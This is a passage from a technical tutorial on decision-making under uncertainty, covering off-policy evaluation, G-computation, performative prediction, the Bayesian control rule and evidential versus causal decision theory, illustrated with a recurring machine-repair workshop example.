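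If the machine is still unrepaired, both mechanics can conclude that the first one's light was green, and the common belief in a fault falls from 0.30 to 0.05. If neither had been supposed to repair it, they would learn nothing from the same inaction, and the belief would stay at 0.30. Mahajan and Mannan's example of two devices on a shared radio channel works similarly. Each device knows whether it has a packet waiting, and both see what was sent in the last step. If the prescription is to send whenever a device has a packet, a device that sent nothing must have had none.

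If the team members share all their information, none of it is private, so a prescription is just an action and the method becomes ordinary planning with belief states. The method becomes the designer's approach if they share nothing, because the coordinator then knows as little as the designer. Yüksel points out that the method depends on some common knowledge, whereas the modified standard form works for any team whose members act in a fixed order.

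Sharing reduces the work only if little remains private. If observations have two possible values and the delay is four steps, each controller has 16 possible private records and therefore $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ prescriptions. Two controllers then have about 4.3 billion pairs of prescriptions at every step. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two controllers with separate observations is *NEXP-complete*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

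## Judging a new strategy from records made under an old one

A workshop that has followed one strategy for years may want to know what it would earn under another before trying it. If the system model is the same under both strategies, the workshop can find this out from its old records without first working out the fault rate or the test's accuracy.

### Reweighting the records

Let $d_k$ be the decision rules of the old strategy $\pi$ and $d'_k$ those of the new strategy $\pi'$. By the product formula, the ratio of a history's probabilities under the two strategies is

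$$w(h_T) = \frac{P^{\pi'}(h_T)}{P^{\pi}(h_T)} = \frac{\prod_k d'_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\;\prod_k p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\prod_k d_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\;\prod_k p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)} = \prod_k \frac{d'_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})}{d_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})}.$$

The system model's terms cancel, so we can calculate the weight $w$ from the two strategies alone. The value of the new strategy is then an average over histories from the old one:

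$$V^{\pi'} = \sum_{h_T} P^{\pi}(h_T)\,w(h_T)\,r(h_T) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(h^{(i)})\,r(h^{(i)}),$$

where $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(n)}$ are the recorded histories. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. A history that the new strategy would produce twice as often counts double.

Suppose the old operator tossed a coin to decide whether to test. After a red light they repaired the machine half the time, and after a green light they ran it 80 per cent of the time, choosing at random in each case. The workshop is considering "test, repair after red, run after green". A history in which the operator tested, saw red and repaired has weight 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. One in which they tested, saw green and ran the machine has weight 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. Typical records for 2,000 machines would look like this:

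| History | Records | Weight | Weighted records | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test, red, repair, works | 205 | 4 | 820 | 5.5 |
| test, green, run, works | 448 | 2.5 | 1,120 | 9.5 |
| test, green, run, fails | 24 | 2.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| all others | 1,323 | 0 | 0 | not needed |

The weighted payoffs add up to 15,120, or 7.56 per machine, the value we calculated earlier from the system model. A plain average over the 677 records that agree with the new strategy gives 7.93. This is too high, because the old operator's choices matched the new strategy more often after green than after red.

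*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a test of the method on the search engine Bing. An advertisement needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above Bing's search results instead of in the sidebar. For five weeks, the engine multiplied the reserves by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million pages of results. By reweighting these pages, the researchers estimated the advertisements, clicks and revenue per page at other reserve levels. Their estimates for reserves about 18 per cent lower closely matched measurements from separate pages where Bing had actually lowered them. The researchers knew how the engine placed advertisements but didn't need to know how users decide what to click, because the click probabilities cancelled out of the weights.

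### Where the records run out

Reweighting requires *overlap*, which means that the old strategy must give a positive probability to every action that the new one might take after the same history. Suppose the old operator always tested the machine, then repaired it after a red light and ran it after a green one. The workshop now wants to know the value of testing the machine and running it after either light. The records contain no "test, red, run" histories, which would make up 41 per cent of histories under the new strategy. The green histories contribute 0.56 × 9.5 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 5.31. The payoff in the red histories could be anything from −0.5 to 9.5, so the value of the new strategy lies between 5.10 and 9.20. The true value is 6.5, but more records from the old operator would not narrow the range.

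The Bing researchers used a similar bound for histories that are merely rare in the records. They set very large weights to zero and then allowed for the widest range the discarded payoffs could cover. Their margin of error has one part for the limited number of records and another for the lack of exploration, so it also indicates whether to collect more records or randomise more widely. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, methods that search old records for a better strategy guard against poor overlap by using a pessimistic estimate of each strategy's value or by staying close to the old strategy. A workshop using the pessimistic estimate would value the new strategy here at 5.10 and keep the old one, which is worth 7.56.

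Even with overlap, reweighting becomes unreliable over many steps. If the old operator chose between two actions by coin toss at each of $T$ steps and the new strategy is deterministic, only about one record in $2^T$ agrees with the new strategy at every step, and that record gets weight $2^T$. With twenty steps, the estimate depends on about one record in a million.

Small differences between strategies also compound over time. Suppose the old strategy tests with probability 0.5 each day and the new one with probability 0.6. The mean squared weight for one day is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. The daily weights are multiplied together, so the variance of the weight after $T$ days is $1.04^T - 1$, which is 0.04 for one day, about 50 for 100 days and about 2,550 for 200. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) derives a formula of this form for another example. It also shows that the exponential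 growth remains when the estimate is divided by the total weight instead of the number of records, a common way to steady it. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, even with this change, the number of records needed to reduce the error by a constant factor can grow at least as fast as $2^T$.

If payoffs arrive along the way, we can weight each one by the ratios up to that step only, since later actions cannot affect it. This does not always reduce the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example in which it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24. Errors at different steps can partly offset each other, and the new weights may weaken that effect. If the agent sees the full state, another option is to weight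 each payoff by how often the new strategy reaches that state and takes that action, relative to the old one. Under suitable conditions, the variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps. Liu and colleagues assume that these relative frequencies are known exactly, but in practice we have to estimate them.

### Regimes and the G-computation formula

Doctors adjust a patient's dose of anticoagulant after each blood test, often using informal criteria they do not write down. A statistician who wants to use their records to evaluate a definite dosing rule faces the same problem as the workshop, but does not know the old strategy. Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez developed a framework for such problems in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (2010).

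They introduce a *regime indicator* $\sigma$, which specifies the circumstances in which the actions and observations arise. Here we need two values: "old" for the circumstances of the records and "new" for a strategy that someone might adopt. The indicator is not a random variable. It selects which probability distribution applies, as the superscript $\pi$ did earlier. *Simple stability* is the condition that

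$$P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k;\, \sigma = \text{old}) = P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k;\, \sigma = \text{new})$$

for every history and action that can occur under both regimes. This is invariance for a particular pair of regimes, where the history contains only what is in the records. The same machines and operators can therefore satisfy the condition with detailed records and violate it with sparse ones.

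If simple stability and overlap both hold, the probability of a history under the new strategy is

$$P(h_T;\, \text{new}) = \prod_k d'_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1}) \times \prod_k P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k;\, \text{old}).$$

This is the product formula with one strategy replaced by another. Summing over everything except the final outcome gives the *G-computation formula*, which James Robins published in 1986. Dawid and Didelez evaluate it backwards from the last step, as in backward induction, but with the new strategy's action at each history instead of the best one. For the workshop, this is our earlier calculation with frequencies from the records in place of the system model's probabilities, and the result is again 7.56.

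Didelez (2008), in *G–Formula, Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting and Optimal Sequential Treatments*, shows why the two methods agree. Dividing the probability of a recorded history by the probabilities of its actions leaves the product of the probabilities of its observations. The methods differ in practice when the records are too sparse to estimate every probability directly. G-computation then needs a statistical model of every observation, and reweighting needs a model of how the doctors chose actions. *Doubly robust* methods use both models, and with enough records their estimate is right if either model is correct.

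Simpler comparisons can fail even when stability holds. In one of Didelez's examples, the size of a tumour after the first cycle of chemotherapy may affect both the doctor's decision about a second cycle and the patient's recovery, so we should judge the second cycle by comparing patients whose tumours were the same size. But the first cycle works partly by shrinking the tumour, and a comparison at equal sizes would hide that benefit. G-computation avoids this problem by averaging over tumour sizes, weighting each size by its probability after the first action.

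### Why randomised records are trustworthy

What could justify assuming simple stability? One good reason is that somebody randomised the actions. Let $u$ stand for the hidden conditions, such as whether the machine is faulty. Suppose first that these conditions and the observations respond in the same way to the same past under both regimes, where the past includes the hidden conditions. Dawid and Didelez call this *extended stability*. We can then write

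$$P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k;\, \sigma) = \sum_u P(o_k \mid u, h_{k-1}, a_k)\;P(u \mid h_{k-1}, a_k;\, \sigma).$$

Only the last term can differ between the regimes. If the old operator chose every action by tossing a coin, or by a rule that used only the recorded history, the action gives no further information about $u$. The strategy then cancels from the last term, just as it cancels from the belief state of an agent with perfect recall, and simple stability follows. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2013) calls this condition on the old actions *sequential randomisation* and proves the general result. A researcher who tosses the coin can be sure the condition holds, but when the records come from doctors who say they used only the patient's file, it depends on whether that is true.

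Records that don't satisfy simple stability may still be good enough to judge some strategies. Suppose the old operator tested only on damp days, when the test device shows red too often, and nobody recorded the weather. The damp does not affect the machines. The records correctly give the value of "test, then run the machine whatever the light shows", because 70 per cent of machines work on any day. They give the wrong value for a strategy that responds to the light, because on dry days the light is red less often and more reliable. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions*, give a graphical test for whether records can be used to judge a given strategy. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a strategy which responds to everything observed can pass this test only if simple stability holds. The best strategy will usually respond to what the agent observes,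 so finding it generally requires simple stability.

### The operator who could hear the fault

Suppose an earlier operator could hear whether a machine was faulty, and so ran the good machines and repaired the faulty ones without ever using the test. Nobody wrote down the sounds. The records show only that the operator skipped the test every time, ran the machine in 70 per cent of cases and repaired it in the other 30 per cent, and that the machine then worked in every case.

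A new operator, who cannot hear the fault, considers running every machine untested. The old operator ran a machine with probability 0.7 after a blank display, so each of those records has weight 1/0.7. The weighted estimate is 0.7 × (1/0.7) × 10 = 10 per machine. G-computation also gives 10, because running a machine always worked in the records. But running a machine will work only 70 per cent of the time for the new operator, so the strategy is worth 7 per machine.

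The records include both actions, so there is no obvious gap. Simple stability fails because the probability that a machine works after "skip, blank, run" is 1 in the old regime and 0.7 in the new one. The machines behave the same way for both operators, but sequential randomisation fails because the old operator's decision to run a machine was evidence that it was sound.

In the old records, every machine worked after whatever the operator did to it, so the hidden fault seems irrelevant given the action. Checking those records for an effect of the fault would therefore not help. Dawid and Constantinou discuss such a condition, *sequential irrelevance*, under which hidden variables may influence the actions but not the later observations. A patient's willingness to take a treatment might be such a variable. This condition can also justify simple stability, but not if it holds only in the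 old records. Dawid and Constantinou give an extreme example in which the hidden variable is a random number between 0 and 1 and an action succeeds only if it matches that number exactly. In the old regime the action always matches, so every action seems to succeed. In the new regime the action is an independent random number, and it succeeds with probability 0.

Recording the sound before each decision would restore simple stability, because a quiet machine works when run, whoever runs it. But the records still wouldn't show what happens when a rattling machine is run, since the old operator never ran one. The workshop would also have to know that rattling machines fail, or run some to find out. Suppose the old operator had run one rattling machine in ten. Without the sounds, the records would show that 0.70/0.73, or 96 per cent, of the machines that were run worked. With the sounds, they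 would show that the 70 per cent of machines that are quiet always work, and the 30 per cent that rattle always fail unless repaired. Averaging over the sounds gives the correct figure of 70 per cent for an operator who cannot hear them. Alternatively, the workshop could choose some machines by coin toss and run those without listening, and then it would not need to record the sound.

The old records alone still put the value of running every machine between 7 and 10. The 70 per cent of machines that worked when run would also have worked for the new operator, and the other 30 per cent might or might not have.

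Records of real decisions can mislead in the same way. On Bing, a popular advertisement appeared to help the one below it. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5 per cent of pages where the top one had a high estimated chance of a click, compared with 6.2 per cent of other pages. But when the researchers split the pages into two groups by the second advertisement's own estimated chance of a click, users clicked it less often below a popular advertisement in both groups (4.8 against 5.1 per cent, and 15.6 against 18.1 per cent). The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every advertisement. The researchers warned that another unmeasured variable could reverse the conclusion again, and they recommended randomised experiments instead of more elaborate comparisons.

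### When the environment responds to the strategy

Randomising the actions does not help if the environment responds to the strategy itself. For example, the supplier who reads maintenance plans sends worse machines to workshops that never test. If a workshop tosses a coin to decide whether to test, its records satisfy sequential randomisation, but the value of running every machine untested, calculated from them, is 7 when the true value is 4. Extended stability fails because the hidden condition of the machines depends on the workshop's strategy. In an example from Dawid and Didelez, a pupil whom a school selects for extra tutoring at home may respond differently from one who asked for it.

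Robert Lucas made the same point about economic policy in 1976. Economists had been using models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Some of these models implied that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. But firms and workers base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their decision rules, which changes the relationships in the data. To the government, those decision rules are part of the system model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, as a turning point in macroeconomic theory.

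The usual remedy is a larger model that derives people's responses to each policy from things the policy is not supposed to change, such as their tastes, the available technology and their resources. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, disputes that this makes a model immune to that critique. Such models also assume that everyone's plans are compatible and that everyone correctly anticipates future prices. If a new policy upsets that coordination, tastes and technology alone will not determine what happens.

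In the workshop example, we can restore invariance by treating the choice of a plan as an extra action, taken before step one and observed by the supplier. The system model then has one fixed set of probabilities for each plan. This always works in principle if each strategy produces definite probabilities, because any dependence on the strategy becomes dependence on an action. A supplier who predicts the plan instead of observing it raises a further difficulty, as in Newcomb's problem. However, records made under one plan contain only one value of the new action, so the workshop cannot use reweighting to judge a plan it has never tried. It must either try the plan or have a theory of how the supplier responds. If it knows that the supplier cares only whether a workshop ever tests, then two sets of records, one from a plan that includes testing and one from a plan that doesn't, are enough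 to judge every plan.

### Performative prediction

Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied this problem under the name *performative prediction*. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road attracts drivers to it, and a website that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, says that predictions influence outcomes whenever they concern people, which seems too strong because a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing.

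A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts and still be correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an argument for this from the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows a published forecast $\hat y$, with both between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the line $y = \hat y$ somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. For example, suppose a forecast of $\hat y$ for the share of drivers who will use a bridge results in an actual share of $0.8 - 0.6\hat y$. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct.

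In machine learning, the larger model is a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$, which assigns to each predictive model $\theta$ the distribution of data that results from using it. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces. This differs from Dawid and Didelez's simple stability. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would produce. Developers often respond to changing data by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the latest data and using it. If retraining converges, it converges to a stable model, but that model need not be optimal.

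In the workshop example, suppose a test costs 2, and each month the workshop measures the fault rate and adopts the best strategy for that rate. It starts by tossing a coin to decide whether to test, so the fault rate is 0.3, and the best strategy seems to be running every machine untested, which would earn 7. The supplier responds with a fault rate of 0.6, and the workshop earns only 4. At this rate, the best strategy is to repair every machine, which earns 6, while testing and acting on the result would earn 4.92. The workshop still never tests, the fault rate stays at 0.6, and the workshop keeps concluding from its records that repairing everything is best. Yet, as we saw earlier, testing one machine in a hundred and running the rest would earn 6.99.

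Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a new model can improve on the current one. *Learning* means doing better on the present data, and *steering* means changing the data. At the present fault rate of 0.6, testing one machine in a hundred and running the rest is worth 4.01, less than the 6 from repairing everything. Steering the supplier towards better machines adds 2.98, for a total of 6.99, but reweighting the present records can show only the 4.01.

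Retraining reliably reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved this using three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. The other two describe the loss function, which measures prediction errors: $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature in the parameters, and $\beta$ is the most its gradient can change per unit change in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if this ratio is less than 1. The supplier's response does not meet this kind of condition, because even a tiny probability of testing changes the fault rate from 0.6 to 0.3. Later work extended the result to agents whose strategies change the environment's transition probabilities,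 again under a limit on sensitivity.

Finding an optimal model is harder, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ can be observed only after someone has used $\theta$. Assuming more structure can reduce the number of trials. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases where a model affects a person's outcome through the prediction it makes about that person. The prediction then serves as the action, and the probability of the outcome given the person's features and the prediction can stay the same when the model changes. Overlap is still necessary, because if the old model always made the same prediction for people with the same features, we cannot tell from its records how a different prediction would have affected them.

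The Bing researchers faced this limit too. They estimated what would have happened at other reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They proposed a larger model to include the advertisers' reactions, which assumes that each advertiser has already chosen the bid that suits it best. Randomised scores make it possible to estimate what a click is worth to each advertiser, and then to calculate how the bids would shift after a very small change to the scoring. This method does not cover large changes, firms that might start bidding, or advertisers whose advertisements rarely appear. Including more of the environment's reactions also leaves fewer independent cases in the same records. A model of how satisfaction builds up over several weeks would have to treat all the linked pages from those weeks as a single case, which the researchers considered practically impossible.

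## Whether an agent's own action is evidence about its environment

When the operator who could hear faults ran a machine, anyone who later read the records could infer that the machine was sound. Suppose a trainee who can't hear faults learns to imitate an expert from such records. When the trainee runs a machine, should they also infer from their own action that it is sound?

### Seeing an action and taking one

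In a workshop, half the machines are faulty. An inspector listens to each machine and signs a form that approves or rejects it. The inspector approves 90 per cent of the sound machines and 10 per cent of the faulty ones, and the signature has no effect on the machine. A trainee who knows these figures has two equally likely hypotheses about a given machine, that it is sound or that it is faulty, and each includes a probability that the inspector will approve it.

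| Hypothesis | Probability | Probability of approving |
|---|---|---|
| the machine is sound | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| the machine is faulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The inspector approves half of all machines, so the trainee imitates this by tossing a coin, which comes up "approve". If the inspector had approved the machine, the probability that it is sound would be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A trainee who conditions on their own approval as if it were the inspector's also gets 0.9. But the coin toss didn't depend on whether the machine was sound, so the probability should still be 0.5.

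*Intervening* on an action gives this second answer. We remove the term for how the action depends on its causes and set the action to the chosen value. With $\theta$ for the hypothesis, and $do(a)$ for an action set in this way, the beliefs after a further observation $o$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

if we condition on the action, and

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

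if we intervene on it.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the trainee's mistake a *self-delusion*. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert always opens the box with the prize. An imitator who picks a box at random and conditions on the choice becomes certain of getting the prize, although the true chance is 1/2. The paper is about sequence models, such as language models, that generate actions by predicting what an expert would do next.

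The error grows with repetition. Suppose the trainee signs a new form for the same machine each day and learns nothing else about it. After one approval, the trainee who conditions on it will approve again with probability 0.82. After two approvals, that trainee believes with probability 0.99 that the machine is sound. In the long run, half of such trainees become certain that the machine is sound and half become certain that it is faulty, regardless of its actual state.

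The agent cannot delete its actions from the history, because it needs them to interpret later observations. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) describes a statistician who draws a number from her own model. She would not count it as new data. But if the source she is studying receives the number and responds, she needs to know the number to learn from the response. For the same reason, the action $a$ remains in the term $P(o \mid \theta, a)$.

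Calculating the effect of an intervention also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose that approval triggers maintenance, so that 90 per cent of approved machines become sound and only 10 per cent of rejected ones do. The table's joint probabilities stay the same, but intervening to approve a machine now gives a 0.9 probability that it is sound, because approval affects its condition. No one could tell the two workshops apart from records of the inspector's decisions alone.

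Conditioning and intervening agree if every hypothesis gives the action the same probability, since $P(a \mid \theta)$ then cancels, as it did in the belief state of an agent with perfect recall. They also agree if the agent has observed everything that links its action to the hidden state. Control engineers rarely need the distinction because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, they use actions as labels that select one distribution from a family. The double bar in $p(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ also marks the actions as labels of this kind.

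Ordinary conditioning also gives the right answer if the model describes the person who is acting. The trainee approves sound and faulty machines alike with probability 0.5, and with these figures in the table, conditioning gives 0.5. Intervening therefore corrects for using a model of someone else's choices. Intervening would be a mistake if the trainee's hand responded to a faint rattle that the trainee hadn't consciously noticed, because the approval would then be evidence about the machine and intervening would discard it.

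### The Bayesian control rule

*A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) explains why an agent might be unsure of its own strategy. Finding the best strategy before the first step usually takes too much computation, so a designer can instead supply several strategies, each suited to one possible environment, and let the agent discover which one it needs.

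Ortega then argues that such an agent must treat its past actions as interventions. If an agent knows its strategy and the strategy is deterministic, its actions follow from its observations and add no information. An agent that is unsure of its strategy chooses each action only when it acts. That choice cannot change the past, so it should change only the agent's beliefs about what happens afterwards.

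The last step does not follow in general, because a choice that cannot change the past might still be evidence about it, as with the unnoticed rattle. But the conclusion holds for an agent that picks its actions with its own random numbers, because those numbers are independent of the environment.

Let each *operation mode* $m$ consist of a system model $p_m$ and a strategy with decision rules $d_{m,t}$ suited to it. The *Bayesian control rule* gives the next action the probability

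$$P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_m v_m(h_t)\,d_{m,t+1}(a_{t+1} \mid h_t), \qquad v_m(h_t) = \frac{P(m)\prod_{k=1}^{t} p_m(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\sum_{m'} P(m')\prod_{k=1}^{t} p_{m'}(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}.$$

The weights contain no probabilities of past actions. To follow the rule, the agent draws a mode at random according to the weights, takes one action from that mode's strategy, observes the result, updates the weights and draws again. This is *Thompson sampling*, a method for balancing exploration against immediate reward.

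Suppose the trainee approves a machine and then a test with the usual accuracy shows red. Under the rule, the machine is sound with probability 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, and the trainee approves it again with probability 0.25. A trainee who also counts the first approval as evidence still puts the probability that the machine is sound at 0.67, and approves it again with probability 0.63.

Ortega and Braun derive the rule from a measure of imitation error. The *relative entropy* between two models is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one with a code designed for the other. They look for the agent with the lowest average relative entropy from the expert suited to the actual environment. If past actions count as ordinary evidence, the solution is the mixture that deludes the trainee, but if they count as interventions, the unique solution is the Bayesian control rule. *Convergence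 of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting observations given actions, not predicting both. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) states more bluntly that using one's own actions for inference makes no sense.

An agent that follows the rule doesn't always end up with the right strategy. Ortega and Braun prove that it does under assumptions they call mild, but in his thesis Ortega calls the main one very restrictive and notes that even simple coin-tossing processes violate it. Finding the right strategy is also harder when different modes make the same predictions under the agent's current behaviour. For example, an operator who always tests gets no evidence about whether machines arrive faulty or break during the test.

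The rule doesn't maximise expected payoff either. In the repair example, an expert who knew the machine was sound would run it, and an expert who knew it was faulty would repair it. Neither would test it. An operator who combines these two experts by the rule runs the machine with probability 0.7 and repairs it with probability 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7. The expected payoff is 7 for always running the machine and 7.56 for testing it first.

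### Newcomb's problem as a system model

In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), write this as a decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the strategy as well as the action. In their version, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how its random choice will turn out. If the strategy $\pi$ takes one box with probability $x$, then

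$$p(\text{full} \mid a;\, \pi) = x \quad \text{for both actions } a.$$

Invariance fails because $x$ belongs to the strategy. With the usual sums of money, the strategy's value is

$$V^{\pi} = 1{,}000{,}000\,x + 1{,}000\,(1-x),$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But for any fixed strategy, taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more than taking one. An agent that holds the system model fixed while comparing actions will therefore reject the action that the best strategy prescribes.

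The example of the supplier who reads maintenance plans has the same structure. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that drive either carefully or aggressively. If the cars chose a style at random each day, other drivers would treat them the same either way, and careful driving might get better results. Once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them. Other environments could depend on the agent's strategy more directly, by simulating the agent, as *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes.

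Many learning agents estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's strategy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final strategy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the agent takes is best given that it follows that strategy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable strategy is to take both boxes, so these agents can converge only to that strategy, which earns \$1,000. In response, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the worst case among a set of possible models.

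In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. An ordinary table with no term for the strategy can represent a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether an agent should plan with this table.

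### Evidential and causal decisions over several steps

Evidential decision theory, as noted earlier, conditions on the action, whereas *causal decision theory* intervenes on it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two for a single decision, with hidden state $s$, as

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

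In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the opaque box. If the box is equally likely to be full or empty and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the values in dollars are as follows.

| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |

For several steps, Everitt and colleagues give the agent a joint model $\mu$ over hidden states, actions and observations. It must give every action a positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not condition on an action it was considering. The agent cares about the total utility up to a final step $T$. If $\pi$ is its strategy and $u(o)$ the utility of an observation, the three values of taking action $a$ after history $h$ are

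$$V_{\text{act}}^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid h, a)\,\big[u(o) + V_{\text{act}}^{\pi}(hao)\big],$$
$$V_{\text{pol}}^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid h, a, \pi_{\text{later}})\,\big[u(o) + V_{\text{pol}}^{\pi}(hao)\big],$$
$$V_{\text{cau}}^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid h, do(a))\,\big[u(o) + V_{\text{cau}}^{\pi}(hao)\big].$$

After step $T$, all three values are 0. At a history with no pending action, each value equals the value of the action that $\pi$ prescribes there. The agent adopts a strategy that prescribes a best action at every history.

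The *action-evidential* agent treats only its next action as new evidence, so its belief about the hidden state is $\mu(s \mid h, a)$. The *policy-evidential* agent also conditions on $\pi_{\text{later}}$, the event that all its later actions follow its strategy. The causal agent does not treat its action as evidence, so its belief is $\mu(s \mid h)$. There is only one causal version because Everitt and colleagues prove that also intervening on later actions does not change the probability of the next observation.

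They illustrate the difference between the evidential versions with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected. Infected agents who meet a kitten pet it with probability 0.8, and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. At the start, the agent can see a doctor, who removes the parasite, but the visit lowers utility by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy. When infected, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately.

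Both evidential agents plan not to pet any kitten. The action-evidential agent values avoiding the doctor at −4.3 and visiting at −4, so it visits. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet as evidence that it is healthy, so it values avoiding the doctor at −3.5 and stays away.

This disagreement depends on an incidental feature of the model. An agent that meets no kitten must still choose between two actions that have no effect, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Only infected agents face this choice, so conditioning on the choice counts as evidence of health. If we remove the choice, the policy-evidential value of avoiding the doctor becomes −5.1, and both agents see the doctor.

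The difference is clearer in an example where half the machines in a workshop are faulty. The operator first chooses between running the machine, which is worth 10 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and repairing it, which is worth 6. The operator then signs a form and gets a small bonus for approving the machine, so both evidential agents plan to approve it. In the agents' model, operators approve sound machines with probability 0.9 and faulty ones with probability 0.1, whatever they chose first, and that first choice is not evidence about whether the machine is sound.

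The action-evidential agent values running the machine at 5, excluding the bonus, and repairs it. The policy-evidential agent plans to sign the approval to get the bonus. It conditions on this plan and concludes that the machine is sound with probability 0.9, so it values running the machine at 9 and runs it.

The causal agent treats its current action as an intervention but its past actions as evidence, whereas the Bayesian control rule treats both as interventions. A delay can therefore change the causal agent's choice. Suppose Newcomb's boxes stay closed until a second step, at which the agent has nothing to decide. When the causal agent plans ahead, it uses the belief it will have at that step, which is updated on its first action. The expected value is then \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both, so it takes one. It would take both if the boxes were opened immediately.

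### The case for each side

Causal theorists argue that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and that taking both boxes adds \$1,000 in either case. They hold that an agent's action shouldn't change its beliefs about something the action cannot affect. Everitt and colleagues give the evidential reply that an action which is more likely in some hidden states than in others is information about those states, whether or not it affects them. Treating the action as evidence is wrong for a trainee who tosses a coin, but right for one whose hand responds to an unnoticed rattle. Newcomb's problem stipulates a connection between the choice and the box, so the agent cannot assume the independence that justified treating the coin-tosser's action as an intervention.

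Evidential theorists also point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that by the time the agent chooses, the agent can no longer earn the reward. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

A causal agent can still profit if it acts before the prediction. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay \$300,000 at that point for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs, then takes one box and ends up with \$700,000, compared with the \$501,000 it expects without the contract. An evidential agent expects to take one box anyway, so it doesn't sign.

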